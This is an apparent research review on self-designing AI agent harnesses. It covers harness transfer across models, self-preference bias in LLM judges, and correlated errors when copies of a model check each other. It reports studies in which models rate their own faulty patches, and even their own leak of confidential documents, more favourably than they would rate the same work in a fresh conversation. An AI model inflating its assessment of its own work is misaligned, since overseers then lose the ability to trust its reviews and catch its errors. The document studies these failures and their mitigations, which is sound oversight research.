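Another result from Xu and colleagues suggests a better experiment. They had the designer edit a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash without seeing any runs, testing any edits, or consulting earlier lessons. Scores on coding tasks fell from 73.4 with the original harness to 63.2 with the edited one. The same setup could compare a model editing its own harness with an equally skilled outside model. Neither would have logs to read, so if a model can predict its own behavior, it should do less damage than the outsider.

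### When a harness moves to another executor

If a harness is valuable because it closely fits one model, it should lose much of that value when used with another. Three studies tested this and got different results.

Wang and colleagues took ten harnesses that various methods had developed for one small commercial model on software repairs, and ran them unchanged with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. The average benefit was close to zero, and with DeepSeek, eight of the ten did worse than the bare starting harness. In a similar test on command-line tasks, most of the transferred harnesses also stayed near the starting level.

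The one clear exception was Qwen3-Coder-480B, for which one transferred harness raised the share of solved repairs from 13.9% to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues compared all 108 runs with and without it to find out why. In the bare harness, Qwen wrote its code changes inside shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can break the whole command. The transferred harness included an editing tool that takes the new text as a separate argument, so the quotation marks no longer mattered. Eight repairs went from failed to solved, and in all eight the original run had failed because of quotation marks. Another of the ten harnesses mostly corrected habits specific to the small commercial model, and it did not help Qwen.

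One possible explanation is that fixes for tool errors common to many models transfer, while fixes for one model's quirks don't. The command-line tasks fit this explanation. Agents there don't pass their edits through shell quoting in the same way, so the editing tool had no problem to solve, and no harness produced a similar gain. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known and is based mainly on one successful harness. Testing it would require removing the editing tool to see whether the gain disappears, then adding only that tool to other harnesses.

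The other two studies found gains for every new executor. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and moved it to six other models. All six solved more command-line tasks, with gains ranging from 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5 and averaging about 10. GPT-5.3-Codex, for which the harness was developed, had gained 8.4 points, slightly less than that average. But there were only 18 test tasks, so a gain of 10 points is less than two tasks, and the study reported no confidence intervals.

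*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer model that built harnesses for an executor model working on open-ended problems, such as packing circles into a square. Both models began as Qwen3.5-9B, but only the designer was trained, based on how well its harnesses performed. Ma and colleagues then ran the harnesses with five other models. Average scores rose for all five, by 1.2 to 13.4 points (mean 5.4), and models that called the custom tools more often tended to gain more. Each model had only one search run. Ma and colleagues also report strong results from moving the harnesses to GPT-5.5, but they point out that these results don't isolate the effect of the transfer, because the search continued after the move.

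These harnesses were tested on an easier task than the ones in VERSE. Ma and colleagues developed each harness for a particular problem and then gave the new executor the same problem. A harness for circle packing can contain advice that helps any model, such as filling the space along the edges first. Wang and colleagues tested on software repairs that they hadn't used to design the harnesses. Their harnesses could therefore help only by improving how the executor worked in general, which is where differences between models are more likely to matter.

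In HARNESSTTT, the designer began as an exact copy of the executor, and training then changed the designer's weights. The trained designer got better results on 11 of 13 problems than an untrained designer that relied on feedback in its prompt. Any loss from no longer matching the executor was smaller than the gain from getting better at design. However, the training changed the designer only modestly, so the two models were still similar.

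All these transfer experiments change the executor and keep the harness, so they can show whether a harness has been tuned to one model, but not whether that model had to be the designer. In VERSE, the harnesses that failed to transfer came from a mid-size model designing for a smaller one. The mid-size model had tuned them to the smaller model by reading its logs and testing edits on it.

### The match effect

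Separating these influences requires at least two models, each designing for itself and for the other. In the invented example below, each number is the gain in points over the same starting harness.

| | Executor A | Executor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer A** | 12 | 8 |
| **Designer B** | 9 | 7 |

Model A is the better designer, because its harnesses add 10 points on average and B's add 8. Model A also gains more as an executor, improving by 10.5 points on average compared with 7.5 for B. Both facts would raise the 12 in the top left corner even if A had no special advantage in designing for itself.

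The *match effect* is what remains after allowing for both. Write *G*(*d*, *e*) for the gain when model *d* designs for model *e*. The match effect is the average gain when the two are the same minus the average when they differ:

*M* = [*G*(A, A) + *G*(B, B)]/2 − [*G*(A, B) + *G*(B, A)]/2

In the example, this is (12 + 7)/2 − (8 + 9)/2 = 9.5 − 8.5 = 1 point. Each designer appears once on each side of the subtraction, so differences in design skill cancel. Each executor also appears once on each side, so differences in room for improvement cancel too. Statisticians call what is left an interaction. (Some would report it as 2 points, because they leave out the division by two.)

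Different parts of this table suggest different answers. A study of model A alone would report a 12-point self-improvement. Comparing A's work for itself with its work for B would suggest that self-design has a 4-point advantage. The results for executor B alone would suggest that self-design is harmful, because B gains 7 points from its own harness and 8 from A's.

Someone choosing a designer for B should rely on that last comparison and pick A, because A's greater skill outweighs the positive match effect. They should also pick A as the designer for executor A. Using the best available designer could therefore be good advice whether or not models have any special insight into themselves.

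Each experiment above leaves part of the table empty. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol design for Gemini-3.6-Flash and had the two Gemini models each design for itself, but they never ran GPT-5.6-Sol inside a harness. They could complete a table for the two Gemini models by having each design for the other. But two models from one company may be so alike that each designs for the other almost as well as for itself, so a table with unrelated models would be more informative.

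Comparing results from different studies can't show whether a model designs better for itself than for another model. In the original Self-Harness experiments, each model designed for itself and improved. Wang and colleagues built their own version, in which one Qwen model designed for another. The resulting harness solved 29.6% of unseen repairs, compared with 34.0% for the starting harness. But Wang and colleagues also changed the tasks, the models, the parts of the harness open to editing and the rule for accepting edits, and any of these could have turned a gain into a loss.

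A fair comparison would give both designers logs from the executor they are designing for, the same number of test runs, and the same starting harness. Otherwise, a model that designs for itself from its own logs will beat another designer that has seen only a different model's logs, and it will be unclear whether it won because it is the same model as the executor or because it could tune the harness to the executor's logs. The final scores should come from tasks that neither designer used.

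The comparison would also take many runs. Wang and colleagues repeated one method three times with the same models, and the finished harnesses solved 26.5%, 30.9% and 27.8% of the test repairs, a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If every cell of the table varied that much, it would take about 20 design runs per cell, or 80 in all, for a match effect of 1 point to be two standard errors above zero. With one run per cell, we could detect only a very large effect.

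## Does a model judge its own work too favourably?

When a model writes a new harness, a judge has to decide whether it is better than the old one. If tests can't show which is better, the judge is often a language model, which may favor its own work.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gives early evidence that models favour their own work. Models summarized news articles, then compared their summaries with those of others, and tended to prefer their own. They could also recognize their own summaries to some extent, and the preference was stronger where this ability was stronger. Training a model to recognize its own writing increased both. These results would make sense if models rated summaries more highly because they recognized them as their own.

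A model might favour its own work for more innocent reasons. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) suggests that a model may regard a certain style as good and therefore write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author. As a judge, the model would then be rewarding the style rather than the author. Its summaries might also just be better.

### A good model should often prefer its own answers

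Suppose models A and B both write a patch for each of 100 bugs, and exactly one patch in each pair passes a hidden test suite. A then judges all the pairs without seeing the test results.

| | A picks its own patch | A picks B's patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's patch works** | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| **B's patch works** | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A's *raw self-preference* is the share of pairs in which it picks itself, here 80%, or 30 points above an even split. That looks like gross favoritism, but A's patch was the working one 77 times. *Quality-adjusted self-preference* subtracts the wins that A deserved:

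adjusted = 80% − 77% = 3 points

The adjusted figure is also the difference between two kinds of mistake. A chose its own answer in 8 pairs where that answer was worse and rejected it in 5 where it was better, and 8 − 5 = 3. A judge that made both mistakes equally often would therefore score zero, even if it got many pairs wrong. For this reason, some studies look only at the pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse. A had 23 such pairs and chose its own answer in 8 of them, or 35%.

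Most writing tasks have no hidden tests, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority view of three other models as a "gold" judgment of quality. In one case, much like the example above, QwQ-32B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 93.0% of the time. The gold judges picked QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time, so QwQ's preference for its own answers, adjusted for quality, was only 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over the same Llama model's 52.3% of the time, slightly less often than the gold judges did (54.5%).

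However, a small adjusted figure can hide some favoritism when one model is far better than the other. Chen and colleagues describe the judge's choice as

P(A picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

In this formula, δ is how much better A's answer really is, b is the extra credit A gives its own work, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). Since σ is nearly flat towards its ends, the same b changes the probability less when the answers are far apart in quality. If we treat QwQ's average as one typical comparison, its 0.6 points correspond to a b of about 0.09, which would give it an edge of about 2 points between equally good answers. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had an adjusted preference of 4.8 points on answers about as good as Llama's. That corresponds to a b of about 0.19,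 so its favoritism was about twice as strong as QwQ's, although its score was eight times as high.

The gold judgments are only estimates. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Such errors matter little for the 40-point gap of the smallest model in the study, but they make a gap of 2 or 3 points hard to interpret.

Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were more often right. But when stronger models were wrong, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own wrong answer.

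This seems to conflict with *Beyond the Surface*, where the adjusted preference fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The results differ partly because the two studies average over different cases. A large model is wrong less often, so it has fewer chances to give itself undeserved credit. Its average over all questions can therefore fall even if it favours its own wrong answers more strongly.

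### Favoritism or bad judging?

Looking only at a judge's wrong answers creates a new difficulty, because those questions are hard for the judge and it may also fail to recognize a right answer to them. In the example, A picked 8 of its own 23 faulty patches, but it might have picked some of them regardless of who wrote them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with one from another model that also lost to the better answer. The question and the better answer stay the same. If A picked the faulty patch 7 times out of 23 when model C had written it, then only one of A's 8 mistakes would be evidence of favouritism.

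The study applied this control to 16 models and nine datasets, repeating the set-ups of four earlier studies. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On mathematics questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer, on average, a 32.9% chance of being the better one. It rated other models' wrong answers 4.7 percentage points higher.

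The most surprising result comes from the repeat of the original summarization experiment. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 17.8 points more often. The difference was 22.8 points on the other set, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern on both. Each test had only 59 to 173 inferior summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Still, these results don't support the idea that GPT-4 favored its own work over other models'.

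Some favoritism remains after the control. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, seven of the eleven models still favored their own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. The largest margin was 23.3 points, for Llama-3.3-70B. On the programming tasks, which are closer to harness design, seven of the eleven also showed significant but smaller margins, between 1.0 and 10.3 points. More favoritism generally remained in larger models, but they made fewer mistakes, so their results are based on less data. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's 20.0-point margin in mathematics is based on 20 questions.

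The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results, though with more uncertainty.

The 90% that disappeared still matters to anyone running a design loop, because the judge preferred worse work in those cases too. They have a different cause, perhaps the difficulty of the task or a mistake that several models share. If the bug-fixing agent approves a faulty patch, the company's software breaks whether the agent was partial or confused. The remedy does depend on the cause, because hiding the author's identity can help with favoritism but won't help a judge that can't tell good work from bad.

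Results for newer models are mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, so that a fair judge would have little reason to prefer either. Two outside models scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders, and an answer won only if the model picked it both times. As a baseline, each model also judged pairs written entirely by others.

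Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%. Results varied even within one company. DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favored itself, an earlier V3 model was neutral, and DeepSeek-R1 tended to favor others.

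These numbers don't show that LongCat recognizes its own work. The baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it is roughly half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of which answers the judge prefers. If LongCat prefers short lists and writes short lists, it will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even if it can't identify them as its own. "Equal quality" is also approximate. The two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, more than the 0.25 that was supposed to separate equal from unequal.

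Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having models select text rather than write it. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 that would work best together. The models then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

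Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the strictness of each judge and the quality of each model's selections. They also left out two judges whose ratings barely varied: each gave at least 81% of its ratings on two neighboring scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, which was statistically significant, but not in an analysis that let the effect differ between judges.

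An average self-preference near zero is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues. If some models favor their own work and about as many favor other models' work, the average will be small even though few judges are neutral. Chae and colleagues found large differences between judges. For someone building a harness, the average matters much less than how the model chosen as judge behaves.

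### What the model believes about the author

So far, the judge has not been told who wrote the work it reviews. In an agent, the conversation often shows this, because the model's own work appears above the request to review it. This makes possible a second effect, in which the model judges the same work differently depending on whether it identifies the work as its own. Quality can't explain such a difference, because the work doesn't change.

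Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

- ordinary software repairs
- repairs in which hidden comments tempted the model to write insecure code
- everyday computer use with risks such as scam emails
- an office simulation in which the model could leak confidential documents

In the baseline condition, the user presented a patch or an action in a new conversation, and the model rated it. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch or action right after producing it, either in the same reply or when the user asked in the next message.

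For the ordinary repairs, the official tests showed which patches worked. In a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a working patch higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated its own patches in the same reply where it wrote them, and to 92% when it rated them in the next message. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty patches, which are the ones a review most needs to catch.

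The consequences could be serious in individual cases. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious hidden comment. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the model reason more before answering had no consistent effect.

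Placing a patch in an earlier reply doesn't seem to be enough to make a model favour it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same conversation layouts, presented as its own, it still ranked working patches above faulty ones 99% of the time. The bias was strongest when a model had written what it was rating. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the bias either, because a model that can't detect a flaw will miss it in a new conversation too.

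These exchanges were short, so it isn't clear how large the effect is after hundreds of steps, when the harness may have summarized or deleted most of the earlier conversation. The finding also means that a company may measure 99% reliability when it tests its reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's patches, then use the reviewer on patches the same model wrote, where it is less reliable.

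Telling the model who wrote the work had little effect in these experiments. Average ratings of insecure patches typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

The labels in the story experiment seemed to matter more. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and presented each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label alone moved the average rating by 0.43 points out of seven, from about 4.5 for selections labelled as another model's to about 4.9 for those labelled as the judge's own, no matter who had made them. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. Six both raised their ratings for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude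 Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for supposedly its own selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for supposedly another model's.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range on a scale from one to seven, and half a point is 5% of the ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues called the effect of labels weak because they compared it with the much larger effect of a model's own earlier replies. The tasks also differed. An insecure patch contains a flaw to find, whereas the originality of a set of story elements is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the rating. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall ratings by only 0.2 points out of ten. It raised ratings for novelty but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

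Lehr and colleagues tested whether changing a model's assigned identity changed which options it favored. Through OpenAI's programming interface, GPT-4o often failed to identify itself correctly, so a single line of instructions could assign it an identity, either ChatGPT or, falsely, Gemini. The researchers then asked it to assess a proposal for security software built on one of the two. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the GPT-based software 5.74 and the Gemini-based software 5.62 on a seven-point scale. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 5.60 and 5.88. Over 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and medical chatbots, models significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20.

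These models are old, and most of the differences were a fraction of a point. Telling a model what it is might also lead it to role-play, although adding an instruction to be neutral changed little. The result still matters because the preference extended to products that merely used the model, and a model designing a harness faces a similar decision when it chooses which models to include.

### Choosing other models for the job

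Many harnesses call more than one model. A designer might use an expensive model to plan a repair and a cheaper one to search the files, and it could favor models from its own company for these jobs.

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose helpers. Eleven models from seven companies each worked through long tasks, with a tool that could pass part of the work to any of the other ten. The paper compared the share of this work that each model sent to others from its own company with the share expected from random choice. For example, if a company has three of the eleven models, two of the ten possible helpers for each are from the same company, so random choice would send them 20% of the work.

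GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict. The ratio was 1.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.53 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.48 for Gemini-3-Flash. Anthropic's models chose other Anthropic models at close to the chance rate, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose other Google models at 0.70 times the chance rate.

These ratios measure raw self-preference, because they compare each model's choices with chance and don't account for how good the helpers are. If one company has the best helpers, every model should choose them more often than chance, including that company's own. Models from all the other companies did send a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models, so Gemini-3-Flash's preference for Google's models may just be part of this general pattern. GPT-5.5's preference for OpenAI's models is harder to explain this way, since they were not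 the general favorites, but it is based on only 52 delegations. A better baseline than chance would be how often models from other companies picked the same helper for similar work.

The models often chose helpers poorly. When they had only a list of names, they picked the helper with the best record on the relevant skill 14.2% of the time. This rose to 29.5% when they could look up each helper's record during the task. Yet the final results hardly changed, partly because the models delegated so little work. Even on the task set with the most delegation, they delegated at most about four times per ten tasks. A poor choice would matter more in a harness that sends every job to another model.

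### Where favoritism could enter a design loop

Most of this evidence concerns summaries, answers and patches, and applying it to harnesses takes some care. If a model wrote both of the harnesses it is comparing, a general bias towards its own work may not affect its choice, because adding the same undeserved half point to both scores leaves the better harness ahead. In Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, Qwen3.6-27B similarly compared new research files with earlier ones that it had also produced. The risk there is that the model misjudges the quality of both, or comes to prefer whichever plan produces files that most resemble what it would write.

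The half point matters when the candidates have different authors. The first comparison in a loop is often between a harness that people wrote and the model's revision of it. Two models might also compete to be the designer while one of them judges.

Even a slight bias can decide such a contest, because loops usually add up many judgments. Suppose two harnesses are equally good, but the judge prefers the results of its own harness on 55% of tasks. If the harness that wins more of 101 tasks replaces the other, and the judgments are independent, the judge's own harness will win about 84% of the time. Running more tasks makes this worse, because it reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. With 1,001 tasks, the judge's own harness would win almost every time.

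Self-attribution bias can affect a different step, the review of a change before it is installed. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes a new test hook and the harness then prompts it, in the same conversation, to judge whether the hook is safe to install. These are nearly the conditions in which GPT-5 overrated its faulty patches. Comparing the hook with an earlier version wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent wrote the new one in this conversation and may know the old one only as a file. The designer in Harness², which decides whether its latest edit helped without access to correct answers, could face the same problem if it makes and judges the edit in the same conversation. Self-Harness is much less exposed because the benchmark's checkers and a fixed rule determine which edits stay.

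Labels can slip in unnoticed. A log might refer to "your previous proposal" or "the engineers' baseline", and a folder might be named after the model that created its contents. When a designer picks component models, the list of options usually includes their names.

In Mimosa, one model both designs workflows for agents and judges them. A high score could mean that the workflow is good, that the judge favours that kind of workflow, or that it favours its own work. To tell these apart, one could collect pairs of workflows by two different models that do equally well on hidden tests, and have both models judge every pair without knowing which model designed which workflow. If model A picks its own workflow in 60% of pairs and model B picks A's in 55%, then both judges favour A's workflows to some extent, and the 5-point difference reflects how A and B each judge their own work. Repeating the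 test with true and false labels would measure the effect of the labels, and asking A for its verdict right after it had designed a workflow would measure self-attribution bias.

### Hiding the author

One easy remedy, which Khullar and colleagues recommend, is to start a new conversation for each review. This takes somewhat more computation, because the model can't reuse its work on the earlier conversation. Removing labels that reveal the author is also easy. So is asking the judge to be fair, but that doesn't seem to help much. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, answers favored the option linked to the model's identity 65.6% of the time without an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and 64.9% of the time with one.

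A judge may still recognize its own work from the way it reads. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), Mahbub and Feng tried to prevent this by changing a few words. Models answered questions about long texts and gave their reasons, then each judged its own answer against another model's. When a judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words in it with synonyms made the judge less likely to pick it. The edit affected a judge more when the answer was its own than when it was another model's, so the synonyms weren't simply making the answers worse.

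Mahbub and Feng went further and had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judge then favored its own wrong answers more, even though the paraphrase should have removed any remaining clue to the author. With no difference in style left, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Rewording an answer cannot prevent this unless it changes what the answer claims.

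Having a third model rewrite both answers worked better in *Beyond the Surface*. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in the same lively style, adjusted self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

It is also uncertain how much favoritism there was for Mahbub and Feng to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of reading task, two of the three models favored other models' wrong answers over their own. The third, Llama 4 Scout, still favored its own, but the excess fell from 35.3 points to 6.5. A change of wording might make a judge more accurate for reasons unrelated to authorship.

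Another approach is to have the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on most of these criteria wins overall. When Yang and colleagues tried this, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Evaluators can also use judges from several model families so that the result doesn't depend only on a model judging its own work, though those judges may still share preferences and mistakes.

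Redaction and paraphrase are harder to apply to a harness than to an essay, because much of a harness's wording affects how it works. If someone replaces "run the tests before reporting success" with a looser phrase, the executor may behave differently, and the judge will be assessing a different harness. It would be safer to run the original harness and disguise only what the judge sees, for instance by rewriting the agent's final reports in one common style. If the judge has to read the harness itself, a rewrite can safely remove comments and rename variables, but the overall design will remain, and a model may recognize it as its own.

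## Do copies of one model miss the same mistakes?

Hiding the author's identity can make a judge impartial, but a judge with the same weights as the author may still miss a mistake for the same reason the author made it. The more often the author and judge make errors on the same cases, the less useful the judge's review is.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose the bug-fixing agent gets a share *p* of its cases wrong, a checker also gets a share *p* wrong, and a faulty patch slips through only if both get the same case wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they fall on exactly the same cases. Then

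P(both err) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors coincide in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.6, they coincide in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4% of cases. An independent checker would catch nine out of ten errors, while one with this correlation would catch fewer than four. A company that tested only the checker would measure 90% accuracy in both cases.

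Software engineers encountered *correlated errors* long before language models existed. One way to make a critical program reliable is to have several people write it separately and use the output that most versions agree on. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently, and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. A natural explanation is that some inputs are hard, and people working separately can make the same mistakes on them. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so they share much more than a hard problem.

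### Different models, similar errors

Most measurements compare different models. Raw agreement between two accurate models shows little, because they agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity on multiple-choice questions:

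κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

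For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ = (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and its cause remains unclear. The trend complicates using models to check each other, because the most capable models' mistakes are the hardest for people to catch themselves.

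In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use a simpler definition: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They calculated this rate from two public leaderboards and estimated how it varied with the models' characteristics.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
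| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Choosing a model from another company removes only a small part of the overlap in mistakes. Some models with different names almost always give the same answer when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

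However, two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without having anything else in common, because a good question has a tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this in a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. They then measure how far the pair's shared errors exceed what that estimate and the two models' error rates predict.

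Pairs of models whose writing was most alike in meaning had the same excess of shared errors as pairs whose writing was least alike, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the predicted level and 1 the maximum. Similarity in patterns of wording and order did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured it by running a compression program on the models' answers to open-ended questions. If two models' texts take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share such patterns. With an adjustment for the mix of characters, the excess was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. The link is modest, but it ran in the same direction on all ten benchmarks.

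Their stricter baseline has a drawback for anyone designing checks. If nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the baseline counts much of that agreement as expected, even though a second model won't catch a mistake that every model makes.

Some high correlations between models' errors are partly artifacts of how error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, will have errors that correlate at about 0.86. The models may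 well share biases, but the 0.77 correlation can't show how much.

Shared errors also distort judging when the judge isn't biased toward particular models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the judge was wrong. A self-improving system that keeps its original model as judge may miss some real improvements for the same reason.

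Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

### From different models to copies

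When a model checks a harness it designed, the checker is a copy of the designer, so their errors should overlap at least as much as those of two related models. The closest relatives in the leaderboard data suggest that this overlap is large. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision seems to build on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Copies in a harness usually have different instructions and see different material, which might make their errors less correlated. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) tested a similar idea in medicine in *Social Chain of Thought*. One model creates five specialist roles to suit a patient's case, and copies of it play the roles, propose diagnoses, challenge each other and vote. Coburn and colleagues report that the different personas made the copies' errors measurably less correlated, but acknowledge that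 building every agent on the same model remains a problem.

Slightly reducing the correlation between the copies' errors wouldn't help much. If each copy were wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce the share of cases in which both are wrong from 6.4% to 5.5%. Some patients would also be hard for any doctor, so even unrelated models would make some of the same errors.

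The specialists were still useful. For every model but the smallest, the procedure found 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than a single request did. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it also did better than 35 separate attempts by a single agent. Copies can apparently help widen a list of possibilities even if they are poor at catching each other's errors.

Repeating a prompt may help very little if the model has a fixed wrong belief. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines false answers that models gave with high confidence after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When these models answered the same questions ten more times, with some randomness in the choice of words, 68.4% of the confident errors recurred with the same invented name.

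Suppose a checker always approves 6 of every 100 faulty patches and has a 4% chance of approving each of the others. If a patch must pass every check, one copy of the checker lets through about 9.8 of the 100 on average, two copies about 6.2 and three about 6.0. The extra copies catch nearly all the patches that a single copy would approve by chance, but every copy approves the same 6.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed a similar plateau in *Hard2Verify*. Experts had graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to mathematical problems, mostly proofs, and the researchers tested how well a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20B, could reproduce those grades. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks did hardly better than a single one. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures both accepting right steps and catching wrong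 ones. Pandit and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning works better than repeated quick checks because a checker has to follow a proof step by step. We would also expect the plateau if the quick checks mostly made the same errors.

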